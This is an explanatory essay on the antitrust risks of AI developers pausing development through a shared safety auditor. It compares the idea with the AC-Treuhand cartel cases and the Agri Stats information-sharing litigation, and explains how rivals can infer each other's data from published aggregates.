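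A developer would have little reason to accept the second promise unless its rivals accepted it too. A plaintiff could argue that the companies' shared expectation that the others would accept is the "rim" linking them, even if they signed separate contracts and never met.

Felstead's best argument for the shared auditor is an analogy with sport. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because teams can't offer a competition without agreeing on some rules. A court might also apply the rule of reason to a pause in AI development if an independent auditor used objective tests and had no discretion. The comparison is weak in one respect, since a football team needs an opponent and an AI company can sell a model without any agreement with its rivals. The companies would have to argue that some models are too dangerous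 to sell without common rules.

### What the others learn when one company fails

If Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all signed with the same auditor, and a Google model failed a test of whether it could break into computer systems, the auditor would tell the other three that a model had failed. Anthropic would then have to stop work on similar models, even if its own had passed every test.

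Anthropic also learns that one of its rivals has a model with this ability and can't release it for now. The other rivals can't release anything similar either. Anthropic now has less reason to cut its prices or hurry out a new model to stay ahead.

Even if the notice leaves out Google's name, Anthropic might work out that it's about Google, since it may already know that its other two rivals are far behind. A postponed launch at Google would confirm this. The auditor can't solve the problem by making the notice vaguer, because Anthropic wouldn't know which of its own models count as similar and would stop work that may be harmless. Adding detail to the notice would reveal more about Google's model.

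Companies could also learn from the auditor's silence. If they know that the auditor tests each new model, they can infer from six months without a notice that no rival's model has failed. When the pause ends, the auditor has to tell every company that it may resume. Each company then knows that its rivals are resuming at the same time, which they could hardly have arranged lawfully among themselves.

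Companies could even abuse the second promise. A company that was falling behind might submit a poorly protected model that it expected to fail, to stop a leader whose similar model had good safeguards. The auditor could reduce this risk by exempting models that had already passed, but that would weaken the pause.

### Why good verification makes good evidence

In many antitrust cases the hardest thing to prove is that rivals agreed at all. Companies in a small industry may act alike because each watches the others, and courts don't treat that alone as a violation of Section 1. A verified pause would make an agreement much easier for a plaintiff to prove. Felstead points out that the commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for defecting that make a pause effective also establish that competitors agreed and what they agreed to.

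The contracts in the auditor's files would show what each company had promised, and the notices would show that Anthropic stopped work because Google's model had failed. A judge might also see a resemblance to a cartel, because cartels need someone to check for cheating. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, helped to do this for chemical companies.

None of this makes verification unlawful in itself. Under the rule of reason, good records could help the companies by showing that they stopped only after a failed test and for no longer than necessary. The records pose the greatest risk to the companies if the court applies the per se rule, because it will accept them as proof of the agreement without considering the reasons for it. Keeping the terms vague or unwritten would be a poor solution, since an unwritten understanding can still be an agreement and nobody could verify the pause.

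### Safety as a defense

Even under the rule of reason, the companies would face *National Society of Professional Engineers*, in which the Supreme Court rejected a safety defense. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient towards monitored AI pauses that begin with a failed test than it was in that case, because AI's risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any sale. But a company's lawyer would have to weigh that possibility against the risk of years of litigation, triple damages and suits by state attorneys general, whom federal policy doesn't bind.

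The wording of an agreement may matter as well. Holland & Knight contrast two promises that companies could make. In the first, they agree to slow capability development together. In the second, they agree to invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable. The second would be much easier to defend in court, though it would not guarantee that anyone slowed down.

Joint research might also qualify for the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Developers could rely on the Act when they design a better test for dangerous capabilities together, but not when they agree to a pause, because a pause restricts output. The Act also covers organizations that develop standards, and Felstead raises the possibility of treating the shared auditor as one. However, this protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part, and the auditor's role would go well beyond writing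 tests, since it would also tell three companies to stop work when a fourth fails one.

### The request for an antitrust waiver

Amodei knew about these problems when he made his proposal. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated or at least enabled discussions between companies. He asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before beginning.

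It is unclear how narrow the waiver would be. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes it as permission for rival laboratories to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Laboratories probably don't need a waiver to discuss how to isolate a test environment, but they do need one to discuss how much computation each company may use next year. A waiver that covered only the discussion would not protect the resulting agreement.

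Current and former antitrust officials were skeptical, according to Mondaq's overview. Andrew Ferguson, then chair of the FTC, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it could protect the leading companies from new competitors. Lina Khan, a former chair, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous products and contain no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said companies don't have to coordinate to make safe products, and that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, also thought the existing framework could accommodate cooperation on safety.

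Amodei and these officials may disagree less than it seems. Kanter is right that companies can share many vulnerabilities and test methods without an exemption, and the 2014 cybersecurity guidance helps mainly with this kind of cooperation. But Amodei is also right that a joint limit on progress is legally difficult.

Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose another structure for safety talks. PYMNTS reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies fear that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. The American Conservative similarly argues that regulation would be much harder for new companies to afford. A rule that applied only above a high threshold would spare most small companies, but it would still let the leading companies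 stop competing with each other on speed.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts how the law should treat rivals who agree that safety requires slowing or coordinating the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption. One of them warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards, and another preferred regulation in advance because developers lack the incentive to protect society. At least one expert was open to an exemption for explicit coordination. The Chamber published only selected replies and did not name the experts, so the replies are better evidence of the arguments than of how the profession is divided.

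An American waiver would also cover only American law. The European Commission can apply Article 101 to an agreement made in California if it restricts competition in Europe, so developers that sell there would need the Commission's assurance too.

### What a business review letter could settle

Several of the Chamber's experts recommended business review letters from the Justice Department, and one also mentioned the FTC's advisory opinions. A letter suits a shared auditor fairly well because the companies can describe exactly what the auditor will do, including which tests it will run, what facts it will collect, who will see those facts and what words it will use to announce a result.

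The companies might do best to ask about the promise to stop when a rival fails separately from the common test and the strict information barrier. The department could readily approve the test and the barrier, much as it approved the Electric Power Research Institute's plan in 2000. The promise is harder to approve, and an objection to it could delay the rest if the companies asked about everything together.

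A favorable letter would not bind state attorneys general or customers, and the department could later withdraw it, although Mondaq notes that courts may find agency guidance persuasive. One of the Chamber's experts asked for "prompt (!)" replies. Speed matters because an AI model may be out of date before the legal review is finished.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in federal court in Northern California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this agreement violates Section 1 of the Sherman Act and makes subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*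 (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly accepted the same day. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed three days after the essay that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

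According to Stan, the plaintiffs argue that requesting a waiver showed that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one showed intent. This seems a little unfair, since a careful company may ask for legal protection because the law is unclear. If the argument succeeded, it would discourage companies from raising such questions in public.

The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is close to the reasoning in *Professional Engineers*. They also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). This is a sensible concession,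 because American antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying of that kind.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty is showing that the companies agreed to do anything definite. Endorsing a slowdown doesn't commit a company to delaying a model, and the one firm commitment in Amodei's essay, to admit evaluators, was Anthropic's alone. A signed contract with a shared auditor would have made an agreement much easier to prove. The plaintiffs would also have to show that customers got worse products as a result of the agreement.

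The reported rulings so far concern procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on October 27 (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton 2026) reported on November 16 that the judge had denied SpaceXAI's request to separate.

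### What a trustee could fix

A trustee with strict information barriers could answer much of the objection about leaks. If the barriers held, Google would not learn how many chips Anthropic uses or how Anthropic trains its models. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit could still demand the trustee's files. A court can restrict access to outside lawyers, but the trustee can't promise its clients that nobody else will ever see the files.

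A trustee could also reduce the suspicion that companies are using safety as an excuse to compete less, because they can't easily call a pause whenever it suits them if an independent body runs fixed tests. Whether this works depends on who chooses the trustee and writes the tests. The American Conservative questions METR's independence because it says METR gets part of its funding from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. Rivals might tolerate such a connection in an evaluator that only writes reports, but they would probably mind it more in one that could stop their training.

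Keeping the companies' secrets from one another doesn't remove the limit on output. If four companies stop training for three months, their customers wait three months for better models, even if the companies learn nothing about each other. The plaintiffs in *Buist* are complaining about that wait. An honest and discreet trustee could make the agreement work better, which, in their view, would worsen the harm.

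A statute would deal with this objection. Felstead calls it the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Someone would still have to check compliance and protect the companies' secrets, so a trustee would remain useful.

Without a statute, the companies could lower their legal risk by dropping the promise to stop when a rival fails. Each would promise the auditor only to pause if its own model fails, so the auditor would have no reason to notify anyone else. The company that failed would lose time, but its rivals would face the same test when their models reached the same ability. A joint decision to adopt the test could still draw a lawsuit, though it would look more like a product safety standard than a cut in output. This arrangement would also slow the industry less than Amodei wants, because companies that kept passing could go as fast as they liked.

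## AC-Treuhand: a trustee that policed a cartel

European courts have judged a firm, AC-Treuhand, that collected rivals' confidential figures, compared them with agreed limits and told the rivals how far each had strayed. AC-Treuhand is a Zurich consultancy (*Treuhand* is German for trusteeship) that manages trade associations, compiles market statistics and audits the figures that companies report. In the 1990s it also served chemical makers in three cartels. The European Commission fined it even though it never sold the chemicals.

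### The organic peroxides cartel

Organic peroxides are highly explosive chemicals that manufacturers use to make plastics and rubber. In 1971 the three main European producers, which later became Akzo, Atofina and Peroxid Chemie, agreed in writing to preserve their market shares and coordinate price increases. Their cartel lasted until the end of 1999. By then it covered more than 90 percent of a market worth about €250 million a year, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 10 December 2003* (2003).

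A producer in such a cartel can gain by secretly selling more than its share, so the others want someone to check. A Swiss company, Fides Trust, first did this work. The European Commission's *Entscheidung der Kommission vom 10. Dezember 2003* (2003) explains that the managers of one of Fides Trust's departments bought the business in 1993 and turned it into AC-Treuhand. What the Commission called an "independent body" monitored detailed sales data. When a producer's sales departed from its agreed share, the cartel arranged compensation or reallocated customers.

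AC-Treuhand challenged the Commission's account of its role, but it admitted a good deal. In *AC-Treuhand AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2008), the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, relied on these facts:

- AC-Treuhand stored two producers' originals of the cartel agreements at its offices. It kept Peroxid Chemie's until 2001 or 2002, after the cartel had ended.
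- Until at least 1995 or 1996, it calculated how far each producer's market share deviated from its quota and sent the results to the members.
- It organized and partly attended five meetings that had some anticompetitive content. It also attended a meeting in Amersfoort in October 1998 to prepare a proposal on quotas.
- It reimbursed the travel costs of the producers' representatives, so that the trips left no trace in the producers' own accounts.

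The European Commission's *Commission fines members of organic peroxides cartel* (2003) adds that AC-Treuhand produced "pink" and "red" papers showing the agreed market shares, and that nobody could take these papers out of its offices.

The Commission also found that AC-Treuhand had mediated conflicts and proposed market shares. AC-Treuhand denied this and argued that Akzo, which had confessed first and escaped a fine, had exaggerated the consultancy's role to distract from its own. This possibility was a fair reason to be careful with Akzo's evidence, but the court didn't need to settle the dispute because the admitted facts were enough.

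The Commission fined the producers nearly €70 million and AC-Treuhand €1,000. It kept AC-Treuhand's fine low because penalizing a consultancy for this kind of role was fairly new, but it warned that future cartel organizers should expect heavy sanctions.

### The heat stabilizer cartels

The second case concerned additives that protect plastics from heat. Producers of tin stabilizers ran one cartel from 1987 to 2000, and producers of another group of these additives, ESBO/esters, ran another from 1991 to 2000. The Commission held AC-Treuhand liable for its part in the tin stabilizer cartel from December 1, 1993, to March 21, 2000, and in the ESBO/esters cartel from the same starting date to September 26, 2000.

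The European Commission (2009) found that the producers took their main decisions at meetings that AC-Treuhand organized at its Zurich offices, monthly for tin stabilizers and quarterly for ESBO/esters. They then worked out prices and customers country by country. AC-Treuhand collected sales data and gave them to the producers, offered to moderate when tensions arose, and encouraged the producers to compromise.

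The Commission said AC-Treuhand held the meetings in Switzerland, outside the EU, with "the express purpose of escaping the Commission's jurisdiction", according to The In-House Lawyer's *Commission turns up the heat on cartels*. The Commission still had jurisdiction because the cartels restricted competition inside the EU. In November 2009 it fined AC-Treuhand €174,000 for each cartel, or €348,000 in total.

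### How a firm outside the market broke the law

AC-Treuhand argued that it was at most an accomplice. EU competition law, unlike many national criminal codes, has no separate rules for punishing accomplices. Article 101 (then numbered 81) prohibits agreements between "undertakings", the treaty's word for businesses. AC-Treuhand, which sold no chemicals, said this covered only businesses that competed, bought or sold in the affected market.

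The Court of First Instance rejected this argument in 2008. The article's wording didn't require every party to work in the same market, and courts already applied it to agreements between companies at different stages of production and distribution. The court also reasoned that if only companies in the market could be liable, a cartel could hand its organization to outsiders whom the Commission couldn't punish.

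The court set two conditions for holding such a firm liable for the whole infringement:

1. The firm contributed to carrying out the cartel, even in a minor or passive way. A small contribution may reduce the fine but doesn't remove liability.
2. The firm intended to contribute to the members' common objectives. It must also have known what the others were doing, or have been able to foresee it and accepted the risk. Tacit approval is enough.

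AC-Treuhand stored the agreements, so it could hardly deny knowing about the cartel. The court also saw the travel payments as a deliberate attempt to hide traces of the cartel.

AC-Treuhand lost its challenge to the heat stabilizer fines in the General Court in 2014 and appealed. In *AC-Treuhand v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the fines, holding that an agreement can break Article 101 even if it affects the commercial conduct of only one of the parties. AC-Treuhand had made its service contracts separately from the producers' promises to one another, but the Court still held it liable because it had knowingly provided services whose purpose was to help achieve the cartels' aims.

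In its statement on the ruling, published in WiredGov's *Antitrust* (2015), the Commission said more bluntly that the service agreement was itself illegal. An auditor therefore can't assume its own contract is lawful just because the unlawful promises are in someone else's contract.

The ruling also means that an auditor that charges very little could still face a substantial fine. AC-Treuhand wanted the Commission to base its fine on what the producers had paid it. The court rejected this because the fees roughly reflected how much AC-Treuhand had profited, but not how serious the cartels were or how much it had contributed to them. An auditor that charges nothing, as METR does, might argue that it isn't an undertaking. The court had no reason to consider this argument, because AC-Treuhand was plainly a business.

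### The Advocate General's contrary view

In May 2015 Advocate General Nils Wahl, whose role was to give the Court of Justice an independent opinion before it decided the case, recommended setting aside the judgment against AC-Treuhand. Lexgo's *Advocate General Wahl issues opinion on liability of cartel facilitators* reports his conclusion that a consultancy can't be liable for facilitating a cartel if it operates outside both the cartel's market and any neighboring one.

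The Court disagreed with Wahl, as Informa Connect's *Consultancy Firms Can Be Held Liable For Facilitating Cartels* (2015) explains. He had reasoned that a firm can restrict competition only if it could otherwise put competitive pressure on the others. AC-Treuhand could not have undercut Akzo's prices with or without a cartel.

This is a natural reading of a ban on restricting competition, but it would leave a cartel's organizer free to offer the same service to other industries. One could reply that legislators should close that gap by making assistance an offense, instead of leaving judges to stretch the existing rule.

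AC-Treuhand also argued that it could not have foreseen its liability. The Court of Justice replied that a professional firm should have foreseen it, if necessary after taking legal advice. The Court cited a 1980 decision about Italian glassmakers, in which the Commission had found that a consultancy broke the same rule.

But the Commission had not penalized consultancies in several later cartel cases. In one of them, in 1986, it condemned an information exchange that Fides itself ran for polypropylene producers but didn't treat Fides as an offender. European Law Blog's *The Shortest Competition Judgment Ever* (2015) disputes that the outcome was foreseeable, and this history makes the criticism fairly persuasive. An AI auditor in 2026 would find it much harder to argue that liability was unforeseeable.

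### A quota on sales and a cap on training

Suppose Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agree to cap the computation each uses for training, and hire one auditor to check that they comply. The table compares the auditor's work with AC-Treuhand's.

| | AC-Treuhand | Auditor of a shared training cap |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential data | Each producer's sales | Each developer's chips and training runs |
| Agreed limit | A share of the market | An amount of computation |
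| Reports of deviation | Sent to the cartel's members | Could go to rivals, a public authority or the public |
| Purpose | Fixing prices and dividing up sales | Making AI safer by slowing its development |
| Openness | Hidden documents and travel payments | Could publish the agreement and the auditor's terms |
| Mandate | Private contracts | Private contracts, unless a law requires the audit |

The similarity that matters most is the report of deviation. By its own account, AC-Treuhand also ran an official statistics system, which gave each peroxide producer only the market total and its own sales and share. This resembles the data pools that the Commission now describes as a safer way to share information. If a producer with a quota of 40 percent saw its share fall to 37, it would know that someone had taken its sales but not necessarily who. A report on each producer's deviation from its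 quota would identify the culprit. (How much combined figures can reveal by themselves is at issue in the American case against Agri Stats, which compiles data for meat producers.)

A notice that OpenAI had exceeded the training cap would serve the same purpose. Google could safely obey the cap because it would soon learn if OpenAI didn't, and could then stop obeying it too. If the auditor reported only to OpenAI's board or to a public authority, the audit would do less to sustain the agreement, and Google would have less reason to trust the audit.

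The cartel differs most from an AI safety cap in its purpose. The chemical makers fixed prices and shared out customers, so the courts had no public benefit to weigh. AI developers could argue under Article 101(3) that a safety cap benefits consumers enough to justify the restriction. Neither judgment involved an agreement with a plausible safety purpose, so it remains unsettled whether that argument would succeed. The developers couldn't count on it succeeding, because Article 101 expressly lists limiting "technical development" as an example of what it prohibits.

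If a court found the cap unlawful, the auditor would be in a weak position. It would have to know the terms of the cap to do its job, and it would be helping the developers enforce them. It could say that it sincerely believed the cap was legal, but the Court of Justice expects professionals to take special care in judging legal risks, so the auditor would need good advice before it signed.

AC-Treuhand's efforts to hide the cartel were strong evidence that it knew what it was doing and approved. An auditor that published its contract and its rules on reporting would leave no evidence of concealment. But it would still be enforcing the same cap, and if the cap were unlawful, publication wouldn't change that.

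A respectable agenda isn't much protection either. AC-Treuhand said its staff attended only the official parts of the peroxide makers' summit meetings, where the subjects were statistics, product classification and product safety, all sensible topics for makers of explosive chemicals. But the meetings also had unofficial parts, and AC-Treuhand booked rooms for other unofficial meetings that it said it didn't attend.

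An AI auditor could similarly host a useful discussion of test methods and then hear its clients discuss prices over lunch. Under the case law the Court of Justice applied, a firm can be liable for attending an anticompetitive meeting without clearly opposing it. The auditor's staff would have to object openly or report the discussion to the authorities. The auditor would also be wise not to arrange private meetings between its clients.

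A public mandate would make more difference than openness. AC-Treuhand worked only for the producers, under contracts that no authority had requested. An auditor that checked a training cap set by statute would enforce the law rather than a private agreement.

The case also bears on the proposal for each developer to sign a separate contract with a shared auditor. AC-Treuhand had separate contracts with the chemical makers too, and the courts looked at what those contracts were for. But the chemical makers had also made promises directly to one another, so the courts didn't have to decide what would happen if they had made promises only to the auditor.

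AC-Treuhand had several qualities that people look for in a trustee. It said that its only shareholders were individuals, not the producers, and that it owed its clients confidentiality. Another company audited the sales figures that the producers gave it. These qualities probably made it more useful to the cartel, because rivals who might not have trusted each other to report sales honestly could trust it with their figures. Independence and secrecy do not make a trustee lawful if the agreement it serves is unlawful. An auditor that developers ask to enforce a training cap should therefore find out whether the cap is legal before it designs its information barriers.

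## Agri Stats: when combined figures reveal single firms

Removing company names from shared figures doesn't always hide which company they describe. Agri Stats, an Indiana company founded in 1985, sold American meat processors reports with no names beside the numbers, but many of its customers worked out the names anyway. The US Justice Department sued it in September 2023, and six states later joined. The government argued that the information exchange was itself an unreasonable restraint of trade under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, even though Agri Stats, unlike AC-Treuhand, did not police a written quota agreement.

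### From company ledgers to industry "books"

The complaint reprinted in Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026) describes how Agri Stats collected its data. When a processor subscribed, Agri Stats sent a specialist, who took two or three weeks to connect the processor's accounts to Agri Stats' system. Agri Stats could then download the processor's general ledgers and internal reports directly. For chicken, the data covered hatching, feed, wages, production line speeds and every sale, including the customer and the price.

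Agri Stats audited the data so that processors couldn't withhold anything, and converted the figures to common measures. It then returned the data to the processors in "books" of several hundred pages. Weekly sales reports contained the previous week's prices, while monthly reports used data 30 to 60 days old. To get the reports, a processor had to supply complete data for all its plants, a policy called "give-to-get". Grocery stores, restaurants, farmers and workers couldn't buy the reports. By the government's count, the subscribers sold at least 90 percent of the country's chicken and 80 percent of its pork.

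The complaint reproduces one line of a weekly report, covering marinated chicken drumsticks in jumbo tray packs. The processor could see its own sales and the industry's total, so it could calculate that it had about 19 percent of national sales. It could also see that its price ranked seventh among eight sellers, and how much more it would have earned at the average price. A processor in that position can raise its price with little fear of losing customers, because nearly everyone else already charges more.

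Some product categories had only two sellers, so each could work out the other's average price from the industry figures. Suppose you sold 40 pounds of a product at $2.00 a pound, and the report gives industry sales of 100 pounds at an average of $2.30. The industry took in $230, of which $80 was yours. Your rival therefore sold 60 pounds for $150, or $2.50 a pound.

The audit made the exchange more dangerous to competition. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), which explains the settlement of the case, says the risk increases when competitors are confident that the data they share are accurate, for example because a trusted third party has audited the data and disclosed where they came from. This is a problem for AI safety audits too, because the more careful the auditor is, the more a rival can rely on anything that leaks.

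### How processors identified one another

Many reports began by listing the contributing companies and plants, then gave each plant's figures beside a line number. A processor could often recognize a competitor's plant from something unusual about its operations or products, and then find the same plant in other reports. Tyson's director of competitive intelligence testified that Agri Stats often gave figures to four decimal places, so once he had matched a number to a plant, he could identify that plant wherever the number appeared again.

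Tyson held regular meetings on the prices of identified competitors' pork plants and called the work the "naming process". An employee of Mountaire, a chicken company, considered identifying competitors part of her official duties. A Butterball employee boasted of identifying the companies in a turkey report "with 100% certainty". According to the complaint, processors told Agri Stats over the years that its customers were identifying companies in its reports, and it kept sending the same reports. At least one subscriber threatened to cancel some reports if Agri Stats removed the list of participants.

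Agri Stats' staff sometimes disclosed information more directly. In 2016 a Cargill employee asked her account manager at Agri Stats about complaints that Cargill's ground turkey cost too much. The account manager replied with the gaps between Cargill's prices and those of other suppliers at three named grocery chains. Better anonymization of the reports wouldn't have prevented this. Agri Stats employees often advised several competing processors at once, and the company had no antitrust training.

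Even figures that looked technical could reveal a company's plans. Agri Stats reported how many breeder chicks each processor had placed on farms. These birds start laying about six months later, so the number helps predict how much chicken will reach the market. In 2009 the head of Sanderson Farms told investors that it made no sense to increase production, because Agri Stats data showed that nobody else was going to. Orders for AI chips are fairly similar because they indicate how much computing capacity a developer will have, well before the developer can use that capacity for training.

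### The evidence of harm and the company's defense

The government's economic expert, Marc Rysman, examined how chicken processors reacted to the sales reports. If the reports had no effect on competition, he would expect processors to cut unusually high prices about as often as they raised unusually low ones. He found that they were nearly twice as likely to raise the price of a product that Agri Stats showed as underpriced as to lower the price of one it showed as overpriced.

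Rysman also compared prices before and after 2019, when private lawsuits led Agri Stats to suspend its pork and turkey reports. After allowing for other influences, he found that pork prices fell by up to 14.7 percent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 percent when processors stopped taking part. Bacon prices rose by more than 20 percent after Agri Stats began a bacon report and fell by about 8.6 percent after the report ended. These findings come from an expert for one side, and the case settled shortly before a trial at which Agri Stats could have challenged them.

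Agri Stats denied all the allegations. According to WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026), its main arguments were that the government had no empirical evidence of higher prices or lower output across the market, that the reports did not disclose actual prices or production volumes, and that comparing companies in this way can make them more efficient. The company also argued that meat production had grown sharply since 1985 while prices had fallen steeply. Legal Dive quotes the company's claim that boneless chicken breast, adjusted for inflation, cost a third of what it did when the service began.

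The fall in chicken prices is good evidence that producing chicken became much cheaper, and Agri Stats may have helped. But the fall doesn't answer the government's main complaint, that processors would have charged even less without the reports. The argument that the reports didn't disclose actual prices is weak where an average covers only two or three sellers.

A judge in an earlier private case about chicken gave Agri Stats some support. Petfood Industry's *Department of Justice files antitrust suit against Agri Stats* quotes Judge Durkin's view that the reports were less useful for signaling an agreement to cut production because they lacked production and pricing information. Whether the exchange harmed competition without any such agreement is a separate question, and the Justice Department (2024) argued in a private pork case that information sharing alone can violate Section 1.

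In February 2026 Judge John Tunheim refused to decide the government's case without a trial because "numerous fact issues remain", according to MLex's *Agri Stats' motion for summary judgment in US DOJ information-sharing suit denied* (2026). The parties announced a settlement on May 7. The court had given it final approval by September 11, according to Clough's *DOJ Gets Final OK For Agri Stats Antitrust Settlement* (2026). The judgment contains no finding or admission that Agri Stats broke the law.

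Private plaintiffs have had mixed results. On July 7, 2026, a federal judge in Illinois ruled for several turkey processors on the claim that the exchange was unlawful under the rule of reason, but sent claims of a per se illegal conspiracy to trial (A&O Shearman, *Federal Judge Rules On Summary Judgment*, 2026). In November, direct buyers of turkey won final approval of settlements worth about $90 million with six producers and Agri Stats (Wood, *Turkey Buyers Get Final OK For $90M In Price-Fixing Deals*, 2026). An intermediary can therefore face years of litigation over statistics that no court has finally ruled unlawful.

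### What Agri Stats may still publish

Under the judgment, Agri Stats had to stop selling its sales books. It can still report costs and output, but with these limits:

- It can't name the companies in a report, give their number or rank them. A customer may learn which quarter of the group it falls into.
- It can publish totals, averages, and averages for each quarter of the group, but with few exceptions no figures for a single company or plant.
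- In a report that covers at least half of national sales in a segment, totals and overall averages must include at least three processors, none with more than 70 percent of the data.
- Data must be at least 45 days old on average. If they reflect a decision about production, the processor must have made that decision at least 90 days before.
- Anyone in the United States can buy most of the reports, for no more than a small processor pays on average.

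The judgment also lets Agri Stats' audit team use prices to calculate profits but bars the account managers who advise customers from seeing them. The same rule would suit an AI auditor that also advises its clients. A monitor chosen by the Justice Department and paid by Agri Stats will check compliance for up to seven years. Agri Stats may not punish employees who talk to the monitor.

Some of the limits look weak. An average for a quarter of the group needs data from only three plants, and the rule doesn't require them to belong to different companies. Breeder chicks placed three months ago won't lay for another three, so even with a 90-day delay, the number placed will still give processors a forecast, though only for groups of companies.

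Other critics object to selling the reports to everyone. Basel Musharbash, an antitrust lawyer quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stinks of Rotting Meat'*, said the settlement "legalizes meat price-fixing" as long as the big retailers can join in. This is too strong, since Agri Stats can no longer produce the sales books that processors used to find prices to raise. But he has a point that public data can help competitors watch each other as well as customers bargain.

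The Justice Department took a stricter approach to the age of data in its settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Under the November 2025 agreement, RealPage can't use competitors' non-public data when it calculates a recommendation, and can train its models on such data only once the data is at least 12 months old. The longer delay makes sense because leases often last a year, so a rent from six months ago may still be in force. RealPage also accepted a court-appointed monitor.

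### The old safety zone and five AI developers

American companies used to have a simple test for sharing statistics. In 1996 the Justice Department and the FTC issued policy statements on health care that included a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and costs. The agencies would not normally challenge a survey that met these conditions:

1. A third party ran it.
2. The data were more than three months old.
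3. At least five companies contributed to each statistic.
4. No company accounted for more than 25 percent of a statistic, and nobody could identify a single company's figures from the results.

Companies in other industries widely used the same numbers as a rule of thumb. Both agencies withdrew the statements in 2023 and have not replaced them. The Justice Department considered them too permissive about information sharing. The numbers are still a useful check, but meeting them no longer gives a company any assurance about enforcement.

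Suppose five AI developers have 35, 25, 20, 12 and 8 percent of the group's computing capacity, and an auditor wants to publish the total. The auditor is a third party, waits four months and includes all five companies, but the total still fails because the largest developer's 35 percent share is over the 25 percent limit. Leaving that developer out makes things worse, since only four would remain and the largest would have 25/65, or about 38 percent.

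Few groups of five companies could pass this test, because their average share is 20 percent and none can be far above that average. The test is strict about large companies because when one company accounts for much of a total, changes in the total mostly reflect what that company does.

### What a rival can learn by subtracting its own figure

A company that contributes to a published total can learn more from it than the public can, because it can subtract its own share. Suppose three developers use 50, 30 and 8 units of computing, and an auditor publishes only the total of 88. The second developer subtracts its own 30 and learns that the largest uses at most 58, which is 16 percent above the true figure of 50. If it also knows that the third developer is small, it can treat 58 as a fairly good estimate of the largest developer's use.

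The smallest group learns much less, because subtracting its own 8 units leaves 80 to divide between two rivals. The largest group can work out that the second-largest uses at most 38 units, which is about 27 percent too high. The second-largest contributor's estimate of the largest is the most accurate that any contributor can make of another, so protecting the largest from the second-largest also protects everyone else, at least if each contributor acts alone.

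Statistical agencies use this reasoning in the **p% rule**. They add up the figures from every contributor except the two largest, and consider the overall total unsafe to publish if that sum is less than *p* percent of the largest contributor's figure. The sum is the amount by which the second-largest contributor would overestimate the largest if it subtracted its own figure from the total.

With *p* = 20, the smaller contributors must total at least 10 units (20 percent of 50). The third group has only 8, so the total of 88 is unsafe. For the five developers, the three smallest total 40 (20 + 12 + 8), more than the 7 required (20 percent of 35). The second developer can work out only that the largest has at most 75, more than twice the true figure.

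The table applies four tests to both examples and covers only the number and size of contributors. It includes the limits on any new product category in the price reports of Express Markets, an Agri Stats subsidiary that sells less detailed reports to any buyer.

| Test | Five developers: 35, 25, 20, 12, 8 | Three groups: 50, 30, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 safety zone: at least five, none above 25% | Fails | Fails |
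| New Express Markets price categories: at least five, none above 50% | Passes | Fails |
| Agri Stats totals and overall averages: at least three, none above 70% | Passes | Passes |
| p% rule, with *p* = 20 | Passes | Fails |

The three groups pass the Agri Stats test because the largest group's share, about 57 percent of the total, is below the test's cap on any one share. Yet the second-largest group can estimate the largest group's figure to within 16 percent. The p% rule measures how closely a rival can make such an estimate, which counting contributors and capping the largest share does not.

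But the p% rule underestimates the risk in AI because it assumes that the second-largest company knows nothing about the smaller ones. AI developers can learn much about each other from financial filings, chip suppliers and data center announcements. Suppose the second-largest developer can estimate the combined capacity of the three smallest to within 10 percent, at between 36 and 44 of the 100 units. It subtracts that estimate and its own 25 from the total, and finds that the largest has between 31 and 39. Those figures are within about 11 percent of the true 35, so the total is no longer safe.

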